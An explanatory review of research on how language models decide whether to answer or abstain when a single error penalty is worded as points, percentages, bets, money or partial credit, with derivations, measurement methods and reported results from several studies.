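# How language models decide to answer or abstain when the same error penalty is worded differently

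## When do two descriptions state the same error penalty?

A language model can answer a question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstaining makes sense when the answer is likely to be wrong and a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. To test how well a model makes this choice, researchers put an error penalty in the prompt, which tells the model how bad a wrong answer is compared with a right answer and with abstaining. A prompt can express the same penalty by deducting points for mistakes, naming a minimum probability of being right, describing a bet, or attaching a sum of money to the outcome.

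Two wordings are equivalent if an agent that maximizes expected payoff would answer and decline exactly the same questions under both. Wording invariance means making the same decision on each question under all equivalent wordings. A decision flip occurs when a model answers a question under one wording and declines it under an equivalent one. Counting flips requires knowing which wordings are equivalent, and working that out takes a little algebra and several assumptions that prompts rarely state.

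Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed were graded this way. They propose deducting points for mistakes and stating the penalty in the prompt, to give the model a confidence threshold for answering.

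### From payoffs to a threshold

Take a quiz question: in which year did the Suez Canal open? Suppose that a model's best answer is 1869 and that its credence in this answer, meaning its degree of belief that the answer is right, is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Whether language models have credences at all is a matter of dispute. The derivation only needs an agent that has one.)

Let G be the payoff for a right answer, L the amount that a wrong answer loses, and A the payoff for abstaining. Write p for the credence. The expected payoff of answering weights each outcome by its probability:

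p × G − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining brings A for certain, so answering pays more exactly when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than A. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > A + L, and dividing by G + L gives the rule:

answer when p > (A + L) / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the threshold, t. The division is valid as long as a right answer has a higher payoff than a wrong one. The payoff for abstaining must also lie between those two payoffs, since otherwise one option is better at every credence.

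If the quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know", the threshold is t = (0 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The credence of 0.8 is above this threshold, and answering has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At a credence of 0.7, the expected payoff would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the agent would do better to abstain. Ordinary grading has G = 1, L = 0 and A = 0, which makes the threshold 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer.

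Relative to abstaining, a right answer gains G − A and a wrong one loses A + L, so answering is the better choice when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed (A + L)/(G − A). The choice depends only on this ratio, which is 3 for the quiz above. Any rule with a ratio of 3 has a threshold of 0.75, whether the stakes are fractions of a point or hundreds of dollars. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, estimates from a model's decisions how it weighs one kind of error against the other. It reports only the ratio of the two weights, because their absolute size can't be inferred from decisions.

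### A threshold of 0.75 in seven wordings

The table below states the same threshold in seven ways and works out the quiz question under each wording, at credences of 0.8 and 0.7.

| Wording | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | At 0.8: answering / abstaining | At 0.7: answering / abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +1 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 / 0 | −0.2 / 0 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 / 0.75 | 0.7 / 0.75 |
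| Rescaled points | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.05 / 0 | −0.05 / 0 |
| Probability: "answer only if more than 75% sure" | none given | none given | none given | 0.8 is above 0.75 | 0.7 is below 0.75 |
| Bet: risk 3 to win 1 | +1 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 / 0 | −0.2 / 0 |
| Money | +$100 | −$300 | $0 | $20 / $0 | −$20 / $0 |
| Costs of error: a wrong answer costs three times as much as a withheld right one | 0 | −3 | −1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong | −0.6 / −0.8 | −0.9 / −0.7 |

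Answering comes out ahead in every row at 0.8 and behind in every row at 0.7.

The points, rescaled and partial-credit rows are the same payoffs on different scales. Multiplying the points payoffs (1, −3, 0) by 0.25 gives the rescaled payoffs (0.25, −0.75, 0), and adding 0.75 to each of those gives the partial-credit payoffs (1, 0, 0.75). Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected payoff, because the first multiplies both expected payoffs by the same positive number and the second raises both by the same amount. The same steps work for any threshold t below 1. The points form gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Multiplying these by 1 − t gives 1 − t, −t and 0, and adding t gives 1, 0 and t.

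Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applies this conversion to whole test scores. If U is a model's average score in points and R is its average score with partial credit, then R = t + (1 − t)U. A model that never answers scores 0 in points and t with partial credit.

The conversion doesn't change decisions, but it does change how large a difference looks. At a threshold of 0.9, Moon found that one method of deciding when to abstain beat another by 0.063 on the points scale, and the same gap was 0.006 with partial credit. At a single threshold, only the units differ. When scores are averaged over several thresholds, the choice of form matters more, because differences on the points scale are 2 times as large as with partial credit at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 times as large at 0.9. The points form therefore gives high thresholds far more weight, and switching forms could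 reverse the ranking of two models.

The probability wording states the threshold directly, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. That difference could make a model behave differently under this wording, even though the implied threshold is the same.

When the penalty is described as a bet, it is easy to reverse the odds. Someone who risks 3 to win 1 needs to be more than 75% sure, but a bet "at 3:1" usually means risking 1 to win 3, which has a threshold of 25%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gets the direction right in a set of three matching descriptions: acting above a probability of 33%, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet at 2:1 odds. The bet wins 2 or loses 1, so its threshold is 1/(2 + 1), or one third.

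The money wording multiplies the points by 100 dollars and changes nothing else.

Converting error penalties to the points form takes one more step, because the payoff for abstaining now depends on whether the withheld answer was right. Withholding the answer 1869 carries a penalty of 1 if 1869 was right and no penalty if it was wrong. The expected penalty is 3(1 − p) for answering and p for withholding, so answering is better when p is above 3/4. The points form comes from adding 1 to both payoffs in the case where the answer is right, which takes answering from 0 to 1 and withholding from −1 to 0. Because both options gain the same amount, which one is better doesn't change. The total score rises by an amount that depends on how often the model's answers are right, including those it withholds.

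In medicine and statistics, acting unnecessarily is called a false positive, and failing to act when necessary is called a false negative. In a quiz, a wrong answer counts as a false positive and a withheld right answer as a false negative. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* gives the threshold as the false-positive penalty divided by the sum of both penalties, which for the quiz is 3/(3 + 1).

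*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) works through a case with the weights reversed, where the penalty is 20 for a false positive and 80 for a false negative. The threshold is 20/100, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.30, the expected penalty is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better even though the event probably won't happen. The paper also lists eight framings of a single threshold, 1/6, which comes from penalties of 100 and 500.

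### Which form published rules use

Three recent rules for language models express the error penalty in three different forms. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points, with a sentence added to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They cite precedents in human exams, including the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT. They also remark in passing that a penalty for wrong answers is equivalent to partial credit for abstaining.

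*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which the same four authors published in *Nature* in 2026, switches to partial credit for abstaining. According to Moon, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold t, and adds that an abstention counts as that percentage correct, so at a threshold of 0.75, "I don't know" earns three quarters of the credit for a right answer.

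Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the rescaled form to score every method they compare and as the reward in most of their training runs. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The expected score of answering is p − t, the credence minus the threshold. No payoff exceeds 1 in size, whereas in the points form the penalty is 19 points at a threshold of 0.95 and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1.

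The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists three natural thresholds, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9, but its own formula gives 1, 3 and 9. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. This discrepancy is large enough to change decisions. At a credence of 0.7, a penalty of 2 gives answering an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the points favour answering, but the phrase "more than 75% confident", in the same sentence as the penalty, rules it out. A model could therefore answer or abstain without making a mistake, depending on whether it followed the points or the percentage. Moon noticed the discrepancy and used 3 when testing the preprint's wording.

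Another misprint appears a page later, where Kalai and colleagues describe the best behaviour as replying "I don't know" when the probability of being correct is *greater* than the target. By their own calculation, the word should be "smaller".

Both of their prompts state the threshold in words as well as the payoffs that imply it, so a model can obey them by reading the percentage and ignoring the points. Testing whether a model can derive a threshold from payoffs requires leaving the percentage out. Moon does this in one part of the study, with prompts that give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of 1, 3 or 4 points for a wrong answer. The model has to work out the thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 itself. One paraphrase does the reverse. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and mentions no score.

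### What the equivalence takes for granted

All the conversions above assume that the agent considers a loss of 3 points exactly three times as bad as a loss of 1. A risk-averse person might not see a $300 loss as exactly three times as bad as a $100 loss, so they could reasonably choose differently under the money wording than under the percentage wording, which puts no money at stake.

They also assume that abstaining carries no penalty beyond what the prompt states. This may not hold for a language model, because developers train assistants to be helpful, and a model might treat "I don't know" as a small failure. Suppose it acts as if each abstention lost an extra 0.2 points. The threshold becomes (A − 0.2 + L)/(G + L), which is 2.8/4 = 0.70 under the points wording and 0.55/1 = 0.55 under partial credit. The rescaled form also gives 0.55. The same extra penalty lowers the threshold by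 5 percentage points in the points wording and by 20 in the others, because the gap between the best and worst payoffs is 4 points in the first and 1 point in the others. With a credence of 0.6, the model would then answer under partial credit and abstain under points. It is still consistent, since its credence and values are the same in each case, but the wordings are equivalent only for an agent without the extra penalty.

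The thresholds differ if the extra penalty stays at 0.2 in every wording. They would match again if it scaled with the stated payoffs. The prompt alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

The two descriptions can also differ in what the credence is about. "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure" refers to whether the answer is true, while a points rule strictly refers to whether the grader will award the points, and graders make mistakes. Terven and colleagues mark an answer right if, after tidying, it exactly matches one of a list of accepted answers, and they note that this can reject a valid answer missing from the list. A model that knew this might be 80% sure of the year 1869 but only 70% sure of getting the point. It would then be right to answer under the percentage rule and abstain under the points rule.

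The answer can also change between prompts. If a model would reply 1869 under one prompt and 1867 under another, its two decisions concern different claims, and its credence in them need not be the same. To account for this, Moon runs a check that counts only the questions whose answers stayed the same between prompts.

Finally, the prompt has to give enough information to fix the threshold. "A wrong answer loses 3 points" does not give enough. If abstaining earns 0, the threshold is 0.75 when a right answer earns 1 point and 0.5 when it earns 3. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* includes prompts that give the cost of a false negative, 80, but leave out the cost of a false positive. The threshold could then be anything from near 0 to near 1, so the model has to respond that no decision follows yet and name the missing cost.

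A prompt can leave out a payoff that readers can still infer. The *Nature* prompt states the credit for abstaining, but the model has to assume that a right answer earns full credit and a wrong one earns none. Most readers would assume this without noticing. Moon includes a paraphrase that lists all three scores, so the model doesn't have to assume any of them.

When a model's credence p exactly equals the threshold t, answering and abstaining have the same expected payoff, but the published wordings treat this case differently. Under the preprint's wording, the model should answer only *above* the threshold, so it should abstain at exactly 75%, whereas under the *Nature* wording it should abstain only *below* the threshold, so it may answer at exactly 75%. An ideal agent with finely graded beliefs would rarely have a credence of exactly 75%, but a model that uses round percentages could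 often have one. A careful experimenter would separate those cases from real disagreements.

### Why equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice

Economists long assumed that an agent's choice should depend on the options open to it and not on how someone describes them. They did so well before anyone named the idea. Arrow (1981) begins *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* by observing that rationality has been basic to most economic analysis. In the version published in 1982, he singled out this principle as a very elementary part of rationality and called it extensionality, a term he borrowed from logic.

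In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that different representations of one problem should yield the same preference. They called this principle invariance and treated it as essential to any theory of how people ought to choose. Their earlier paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), had shown that people readily violate it. Volunteers chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. In one group, 72% chose the safe programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% of another group chose it when it was described as leaving 400 people to die.

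For decisions to answer or abstain, we can derive, rather than stipulate, that a rational agent should make the same decision under equivalent wordings. Suppose an agent has a credence p in its answer, works out the threshold t from the wording, and answers if p is greater than t. A wording can change the decision only by changing p or t. Equivalent wordings have the same t by definition, and p is also the same if the credence is steady, so the decision must be the same. For the Suez question, the agent answers in all seven rows of the table because 0.8 is above 0.75.

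The argument holds only if the agent's credence is steady. An agent could apply the rule correctly and still flip its decision if the wording changed its credence, for instance if the mention of a $300 loss prompted it to think again about the date. Moon similarly notes, when comparing decisions across different thresholds, that a stated threshold might shift a model's beliefs. A flip therefore shows that at least one of three things happened. The agent's credence changed, it used the wrong threshold, or it didn't decide by simply comparing the two. Further evidence is needed to determine which, and what that means for the credence.

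A model can make the same decisions under equivalent wordings without using the stated penalty. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never flips. Neither does a model that ignores the penalty and answers whenever it is more than half sure, since its own cut-off stays at 0.5 however the experimenter words a threshold of 0.75. To catch these cases, a researcher has to change the threshold as well as the wording. Moon shows that if an agent's credences stay fixed, raising the threshold cannot increase the share of questions it answers, and the agent cannot answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Smolin and Wilder vary both the threshold and the wording. They write instructions as probability thresholds, costs of error and bets, at several matched values, so that they can separate a model's response to the threshold from its response to the framing.

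## How can an effect of wording be told from noise?

A language model can answer a question once and decline it the next time, even when the prompt is identical, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose it gives a date for the Suez Canal under a points rule and says "I don't know" under a percentage rule. The wording may be the reason, but the model might also have declined on a second try with the points rule. A single change shows very little, so a test needs many questions and a measure of how often decisions change when the same prompt is repeated.

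### A test in six steps

1. Choose the questions before seeing any results, and use the same ones under every wording. They should range from easy to hard, since a model that is sure of every answer will answer under any wording. Moon took 500 questions from each of two trivia collections, and spread one of these sets evenly over ten levels of popularity.
2. Write matched wordings at several thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and check the finished prompts. For *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the researchers worked the threshold out again from the text of every prompt. A check like this would catch a penalty of 2 printed where the threshold requires 3.
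3. Keep the reply options and their names the same. If one prompt offers "I don't know", they all should.
4. Put each prompt in a fresh conversation. A model that can see its earlier decision may simply repeat it, which would hide an effect of wording.
5. Run each prompt several times.
6. Compare the decisions question by question, and only then add them up.

### Equal abstention rates can hide flips

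Suppose a model gets 100 questions under a points wording and an equivalent percentage wording, and declines 40 of them each time.

| | Declines under percentage | Answers under percentage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines under points | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Answers under points | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model abstains on 40 of the 100 questions under each wording, but only 20 of those questions are the same. It declines another 20 only when the penalty is stated in points and a different 20 only when it is stated in percentages, so 40 decisions flip. With both abstention rates at 40%, the number of flips could be any even number from 0 to 80. If the two sets of decisions were independent, we would expect about 48.

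Jiang and Zhai (2026) found something similar in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described a line of people in two equivalent ways, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy", and asked a yes-or-no question about the order. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 70.0% of the time with the first description and 72.0% with the second. Yet in 32.9% of the pairs it was right under only one description, the first in 278 pairs and the second in 314, so the differences nearly cancelled out.

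Jiang and Zhai also applied McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, and found no significant difference. The test compares the number of changes in each direction, so it can detect a difference between two rates. It would not detect the flips in the table above, because 20 decisions flip each way.

### Subtracting the flips that happen anyway

Suppose the researcher runs the points wording twice and 12 of the 100 decisions flip. Random variation alone can produce about 12 flips, so the wording accounts for about 28 flips beyond those.

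Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, made this comparison for advice on matters such as medical treatment and investment. They described the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding, and the models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". When they ran each prompt three times on three models, two replies to the same description fell into different categories in 7.1% of comparisons, while replies to opposite descriptions did so in 34.3%, about 27 percentage points more. In their main experiment, on seven models, nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". Only 0.63% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, so a test that counted only reversed advice would have missed almost the whole effect.

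Why subtraction works takes a line of algebra. Suppose that a model answers a certain question with probability a under one wording and b under the other. Two decisions made under different wordings differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two decisions under the same wording differ with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b). Taking the average of these two from the cross-wording figure leaves

(a − b)²

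The expected excess is zero if the wording doesn't change the chance of an answer, and positive if it does. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the abstention rates but not in the excess, because the formula squares them. Both wordings need repeating. If a model always answers under one wording and answers half the time under the other, repeating only the first gives an excess of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25.

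An excess of 28 flips can come from different numbers of affected questions. The model might always answer 28 questions under one wording and always decline them under the other, with the other 12 flips coming from questions it decides at random under both. Or there might be about 57 questions that it never answers under one wording and answers seven times in ten under the other. In both cases we would expect 40 flips between wordings and 12 between repeats. Distinguishing these cases requires enough runs to estimate how often the model answers each question under each wording.

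Measuring the excess precisely also takes more than 100 questions. If the counts of 40 and 12 were independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 12 either way. Runs of the same question aren't independent observations, so the margin should be calculated by resampling whole questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly resample whole scenarios, keeping each scenario's replies together.

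Researchers sometimes try to remove the noise by setting the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. This doesn't guarantee identical replies. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and still found the 7.1% disagreement between repeats. Even when the replies are identical, they hide how close a decision was. Moon ran the main experiment at a temperature of 0, then drew five replies per question from four models at a temperature of 1. All five decisions agreed on only 45% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, and on 67% to 82% for the other three models.

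When a decision is that close, almost any edit could change it, including one that has nothing to do with the penalty. A trivial edit, such as swapping two sentences of the points rule, is therefore a useful control. In a control of this kind, Jiang and Zhai found that shuffling the names and facts without rephrasing them changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rephrasing the facts as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points, and its agreement between descriptions by 12.4, so most of the effect came from the phrasing.

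### What each measure misses

The difference in abstention rate shows whether a wording makes a model more cautious overall. It misses flips that cancel out.

The difference between the flip rate and the repeat rate shows those flips but not their direction. It also depends on the choice of questions. Suppose a model answers when its credence is above 0.6 under one wording and above 0.8 under another. If its credence is between those values for only 3 of 100 questions, only 3 decisions flip, even though the model's threshold has moved a lot. With a different set of questions, the same change could produce 50 flips.

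The difference in fitted threshold measures the change in the rule more directly. To fit a threshold, a researcher estimates the model's credence for each question, plots how often it answers at each level, and finds the credence at which it answers half the time. In the example above, the fitted thresholds would be 0.6 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2 whether 3 decisions flipped or 50. Smolin and Wilder fit such a curve for each instruction, with a separate slope for how sharply choices change around the threshold.

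Two wordings can have the same fitted threshold but different slopes, so that a model follows a clear cut-off under one and decides almost at random under the other. The fitted threshold also doesn't show opposite shifts on different questions, because these flatten the curve without moving its midpoint. It also depends on accurate estimates of credence. If a researcher measures credence once, without mentioning a penalty, and a wording then raises the model's credence, the result looks like a lower threshold. Stated credences are also noisy, so *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* averages five of them and calculates how much apparent movement sampling alone would cause.

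A model that always abstains never flips, and it also passes on the other two measures. Its abstention rate is 100% under every wording, and it never answers at any credence, so there is no difference in threshold to find. Moon reports a similar case. When a line in the prompt instructed OLMo 3 to give only its answer or "I abstain", it declined 97% or 98% of the questions at each of three thresholds. Because it declined almost every time, it showed the pattern that fixed credences rule out, declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one, on only 0.8% of questions.

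One safeguard is to correct the agreement for chance. Jiang and Zhai subtract the agreement expected if the decisions were unrelated but had the same overall answer rate, then divide by the largest value that difference could take. In the 100-question example, the model makes the same decision on 60% of questions, and chance would give 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. The corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For a model that always abstains, the formula divides zero by zero and returns no value, which is better than counting the model as consistent. A researcher can also add a threshold of 0, at which a model that follows the rule should answer every question.

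### When the answer itself changes

A model can also switch between answering and abstaining because the answer it would give is different under the second wording. An abstention hides that answer, so Moon also asked every question under a rule that forbids abstaining, to get an answer for comparison.

Matching those answers is hard because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways. None of OLMo 3's replies under the 0.75 rule matched its earlier reply word for word. One of Moon's results also depended on how changed answers were treated. Moon compared the models' abstentions with those they would have made by declining the answers they rated least likely to be true. On average, the models declined about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than this method would have. The figure fell to about 1 when Moon kept only questions whose answer stayed the same between two prompts, and rose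 to about 15 when each reply was marked right or wrong by its own answer.

Another solution is to fix the answer in advance by showing the model its own earlier answer and asking only whether to submit it. Moon used this method in a separate experiment. It guarantees that every decision is about the same claim, but choosing whether to submit a finished answer is a different task from answering a question, and a model may handle the two differently.

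### When the wording changes the reply as well as the penalty

Published prompts often differ in more than the scoring. The partial-credit prompt that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* uses the word "abstain", while the points prompt in their preprint uses "I don't know". If a model declines more often under one of them, the cause could be the scoring or the phrase. A researcher can separate the two effects by testing four prompts that pair each form of scoring with each phrase.

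Limits on length cause the same problem. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", which gives the model a phrase for abstaining and also keeps its reply short. The line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but Moon notes that the design can't separate the two changes. They may have opposite effects, since in other prompts a request for brevity lowered abstention and permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

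When a test offers a choice between "A. Give the answer" and "B. Abstain", a model may also favour whichever option comes first. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which the order and labels of the options strongly affected models' replies to survey questions. If one wording lists answering first and another lists abstaining first, this bias can look like an effect of how the penalty is worded.

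Moon asks each such question in both orders and averages the results. Averaging cancels the order bias, but the model can still look less responsive to the penalty than it is. Suppose a model picks the first option half the time, regardless of what it is, and follows the penalty rule the other half. Averaged over both orders, it answers 75% of the time when it should answer and 25% when it should abstain. The fitted threshold is still correct, but the gap between these two rates is half what it would be without the bias.

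### Deciding which replies count as abstentions

A model asked for a year may reply, "The Suez Canal was a major engineering project of the nineteenth century," without giving the year or saying that it doesn't know. Whether this counts as an abstention depends on the grader. If one wording produces more of these replies than another, the grader's rule for classifying them can create an apparent effect of wording or hide a real one.

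*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from rigid scoring, such as accepting only an exact match. The differences between prompts shrank substantially when a language model judged the replies instead. The study measured accuracy, but rigid matching can also miscount abstentions.

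Moon checked how abstentions were coded by comparing two graders. One was a language model that judged whether the reply as a whole attempted an answer. The other was a fixed rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure". The replies came from 12 versions of four small open models, under the *Nature* wording at a threshold of 0.75. On average, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and both graders counted these. Another 7.7% abstained without such a phrase in the first sentence, and only the language model counted these. In a further 1.6%, the first sentence contained an abstention phrase, but the language model judged that the reply went on to attempt an answer.

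Undeclared abstentions made up about a fifth of the abstentions that the language model found for OLMo 3, and nearly all of those it found for the other three models. The phrase rule therefore recorded almost no abstentions for those three, so a study that relied on it would have found no effect of wording on how often they abstained, even if there was one.

Moon also labelled 300 replies by hand, without knowing which model had produced them, and settled the doubtful cases after comparing labels with those of a second language model. On the 240 replies drawn at random, the main grader agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time and the phrase rule 83.8%. These results favour the main grader, a language model, over the phrase rule, although the random sample covered only one prompt.

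Two of the hypotheses that Moon had fixed in advance had different results under the main grader and the phrase rule. With the main grader, models answered 6.2 percentage points more often on average when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. With the phrase rule, they answered 3.2 points less often. The other hypothesis was that models decline more right answers than they would if they went by their own estimates of whether they know the answer. Results from the phrase rule supported this and those from the main grader did not, but there were enough abstentions under the phrase rule to test only four of the 12 versions. On those four, the excess of declined right answers per 100 abstentions was 0.2 with the main grader and 17.2 with the phrase rule.

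Telling the model exactly how to abstain almost removes this problem. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the two graders disagreed about only 0.4% of replies. But the same line raised abstention above 90%, leaving few answered questions that a change in wording could affect. Since the line makes replies easier to count but changes the model's usual behaviour, a researcher can run the test with and without it to see whether the result holds.

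Some replies fit no category, and leaving them out can also bias the comparison. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read the model's replies to all 16 of their prompts. This removed very few cases for most models, but for Llama 3.1 70B it removed 37% of the cases based on Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. If unreadable replies are more common when a model is unsure, such a filter removes the cases in which a change of wording is most likely to flip the decision.

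## Do models abstain equally often under points, probabilities and partial credit?

The small open models that have been compared directly do not abstain equally often. Moon stated a threshold of 0.75 in four equivalent wordings. Average abstention was 10% when the prompt gave only a percentage, 24% when it used points, and 35% when it gave a percentage with partial credit. These differences are hard to interpret because the prompts also vary in what they call an abstention and in whether they mention a score.

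### Four equivalent wordings and three controls

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 families. Moon used three versions from each family: one trained to imitate example replies, one trained further on comparisons between better and worse replies, and the released model. Because the checkpoints are stages of four models, and the developers of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 used almost the same later training, they are not 12 independent cases.

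The wording comparison used 500 short-answer questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. Each model gave one reply per prompt.

| Prompt | Key phrase | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original partial-credit rule | "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" | 20% |
| Points | "mistakes are penalized 3 points" | 24% |
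| Paraphrase A: percentage and partial credit | "'I don't know' earns 0.75 points" | 35% |
| Paraphrase B: percentage alone | "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure" | 10% |
| Control: original rule with a request for brevity | "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| Control: original rule with a fixed reply format | "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| Control: permission, no threshold | "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | 55% |

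The original rule, the points wording and the two paraphrases describe the same penalty in different words. The prompts with a request for brevity or a fixed reply format contain the original rule unchanged, so their threshold is also 0.75. The permission prompt contains no penalty, so it has no threshold. When the prompt was only the question, the models abstained 4% of the time.

The points wording states the percentage as well as the scores, so it doesn't test points alone. The original rule and both paraphrases also state the percentage, so mistakes in deriving the threshold can't explain the differences between these four wordings, unless a model ignored the percentage and tried to calculate one from the scores.

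All four equivalent wordings produced too little abstention. When Moon forced the models to answer, they were right 35% to 61% of the time, depending on the version. Moon also estimated how often they should have abstained. Each model rated whether its own answer was true, and Moon adjusted these ratings to match how often such answers were right. With the threshold of 0.75, the adjusted ratings implied that the models should have abstained 83% of the time on average. Under the original rule, all 12 versions lost points overall, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

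### What else differs between the wordings

The original rule and paraphrase B use the word "abstain", while the points wording and paraphrase A use "I don't know". The original rule and paraphrase A give 75% credit for abstaining and specify when to decline, while the points wording and paraphrase B give no such credit and specify when to answer. The four averages show a pattern when arranged by these differences.

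| | "abstain" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline if below 75%, with credit for declining | 20% (original rule) | 35% (paraphrase A) |
| Answer only if above 75%, with no credit for declining | 10% (paraphrase B) | 24% (points) |

Abstention is 14 or 15 percentage points higher with "I don't know" than with "abstain" in both rows, and 10 or 11 percentage points higher in the top row than in the bottom row with either phrase. The points wording and the original rule differ by only 4 percentage points, perhaps because two larger effects nearly cancel out. The points wording uses "I don't know", which is associated with more abstention, but gives no credit for abstaining. This pattern suggests that the points wording would have an abstention rate of about 10% if it used "abstain" instead, half that of the original rule.

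This is only arithmetic on four averages, and Moon didn't design the prompts to separate these effects. The rows differ in two ways, so the extra abstention in the top row could come from the credit or from the instruction to decline. Paraphrase B also leaves out the three scores that the points wording lists.

Moon gives no margin of error for the differences between wordings. In the same study, a drop of 5.5 points between two thresholds had a margin of 0.8 points either way. The 4-point difference between the points wording and the original rule is therefore probably not due to chance in which questions Moon chose.

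However, asking for a few words, which has nothing to do with the penalty, lowered abstention from 20% to 9%, slightly more than replacing the original rule with paraphrase B did. One possible reason is that many abstentions under the original rule were long replies that discussed the subject without giving an answer, which is harder to do in a few words. Whatever the reason, the low rate under paraphrase B could come from some incidental feature of the sentence rather than from stating the penalty as a probability.

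Another limitation is that Moon tested the paraphrases at only one threshold. A wording might raise the confidence a model needs before it answers, or it might make the model more inclined to say "I don't know" whatever its confidence. At a single threshold, both would appear as a higher abstention rate.

### OLMo 3 under each wording

Models also differed widely around these averages. Under the original rule, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of the questions, compared with 10% for SmolLM3, 6% for OLMo 2 and 4% for Tulu 3. The three versions of OLMo 3 account for about three quarters of the abstentions in the 20% average.

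Moon reports separate results for the paraphrases only for the released OLMo 3. This model also received the prompt that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer but doesn't mention 75%. The rates below come from the phrase rule, which counts an abstention only if the first sentence declares one, so the rate for the original rule is 62% here and not 70%.

| Prompt given to OLMo 3 | Abstention |
|---|---|
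| Original rule with a request for brevity | 3% |
| Percentage alone (paraphrase B) | 7% |
| Points alone | 58% |
| Original partial-credit rule | 62% |
| Original rule with the "I abstain" format | 97% |
| Percentage and partial credit (paraphrase A) | 98% |

Paraphrases A and B both specify 75%, but OLMo 3 answered 12 of the 500 questions under A and 464 under B. Its decision therefore changed on at least 452 questions (90%), if all 12 it answered under A were also answered under B, and on at most 476 (95%), if none were.

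Miscounted abstentions can't explain this difference. Under the original rule, the phrase rule missed abstentions in about 14% of OLMo 3's replies. If it missed as many under paraphrase B, the true abstention rate there would be about 22%, still far below 98%. Random variation can't explain the difference either, because it would change individual decisions in both directions and wouldn't move the overall rate that far.

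OLMo 3 answered 211 questions when the prompt contained only the points and 464 when it contained only the percentage, so at least 253 decisions, just over half, changed between the two prompts. This is the study's closest comparison to the one in this section's title, though the two prompts also use different phrases for abstaining.

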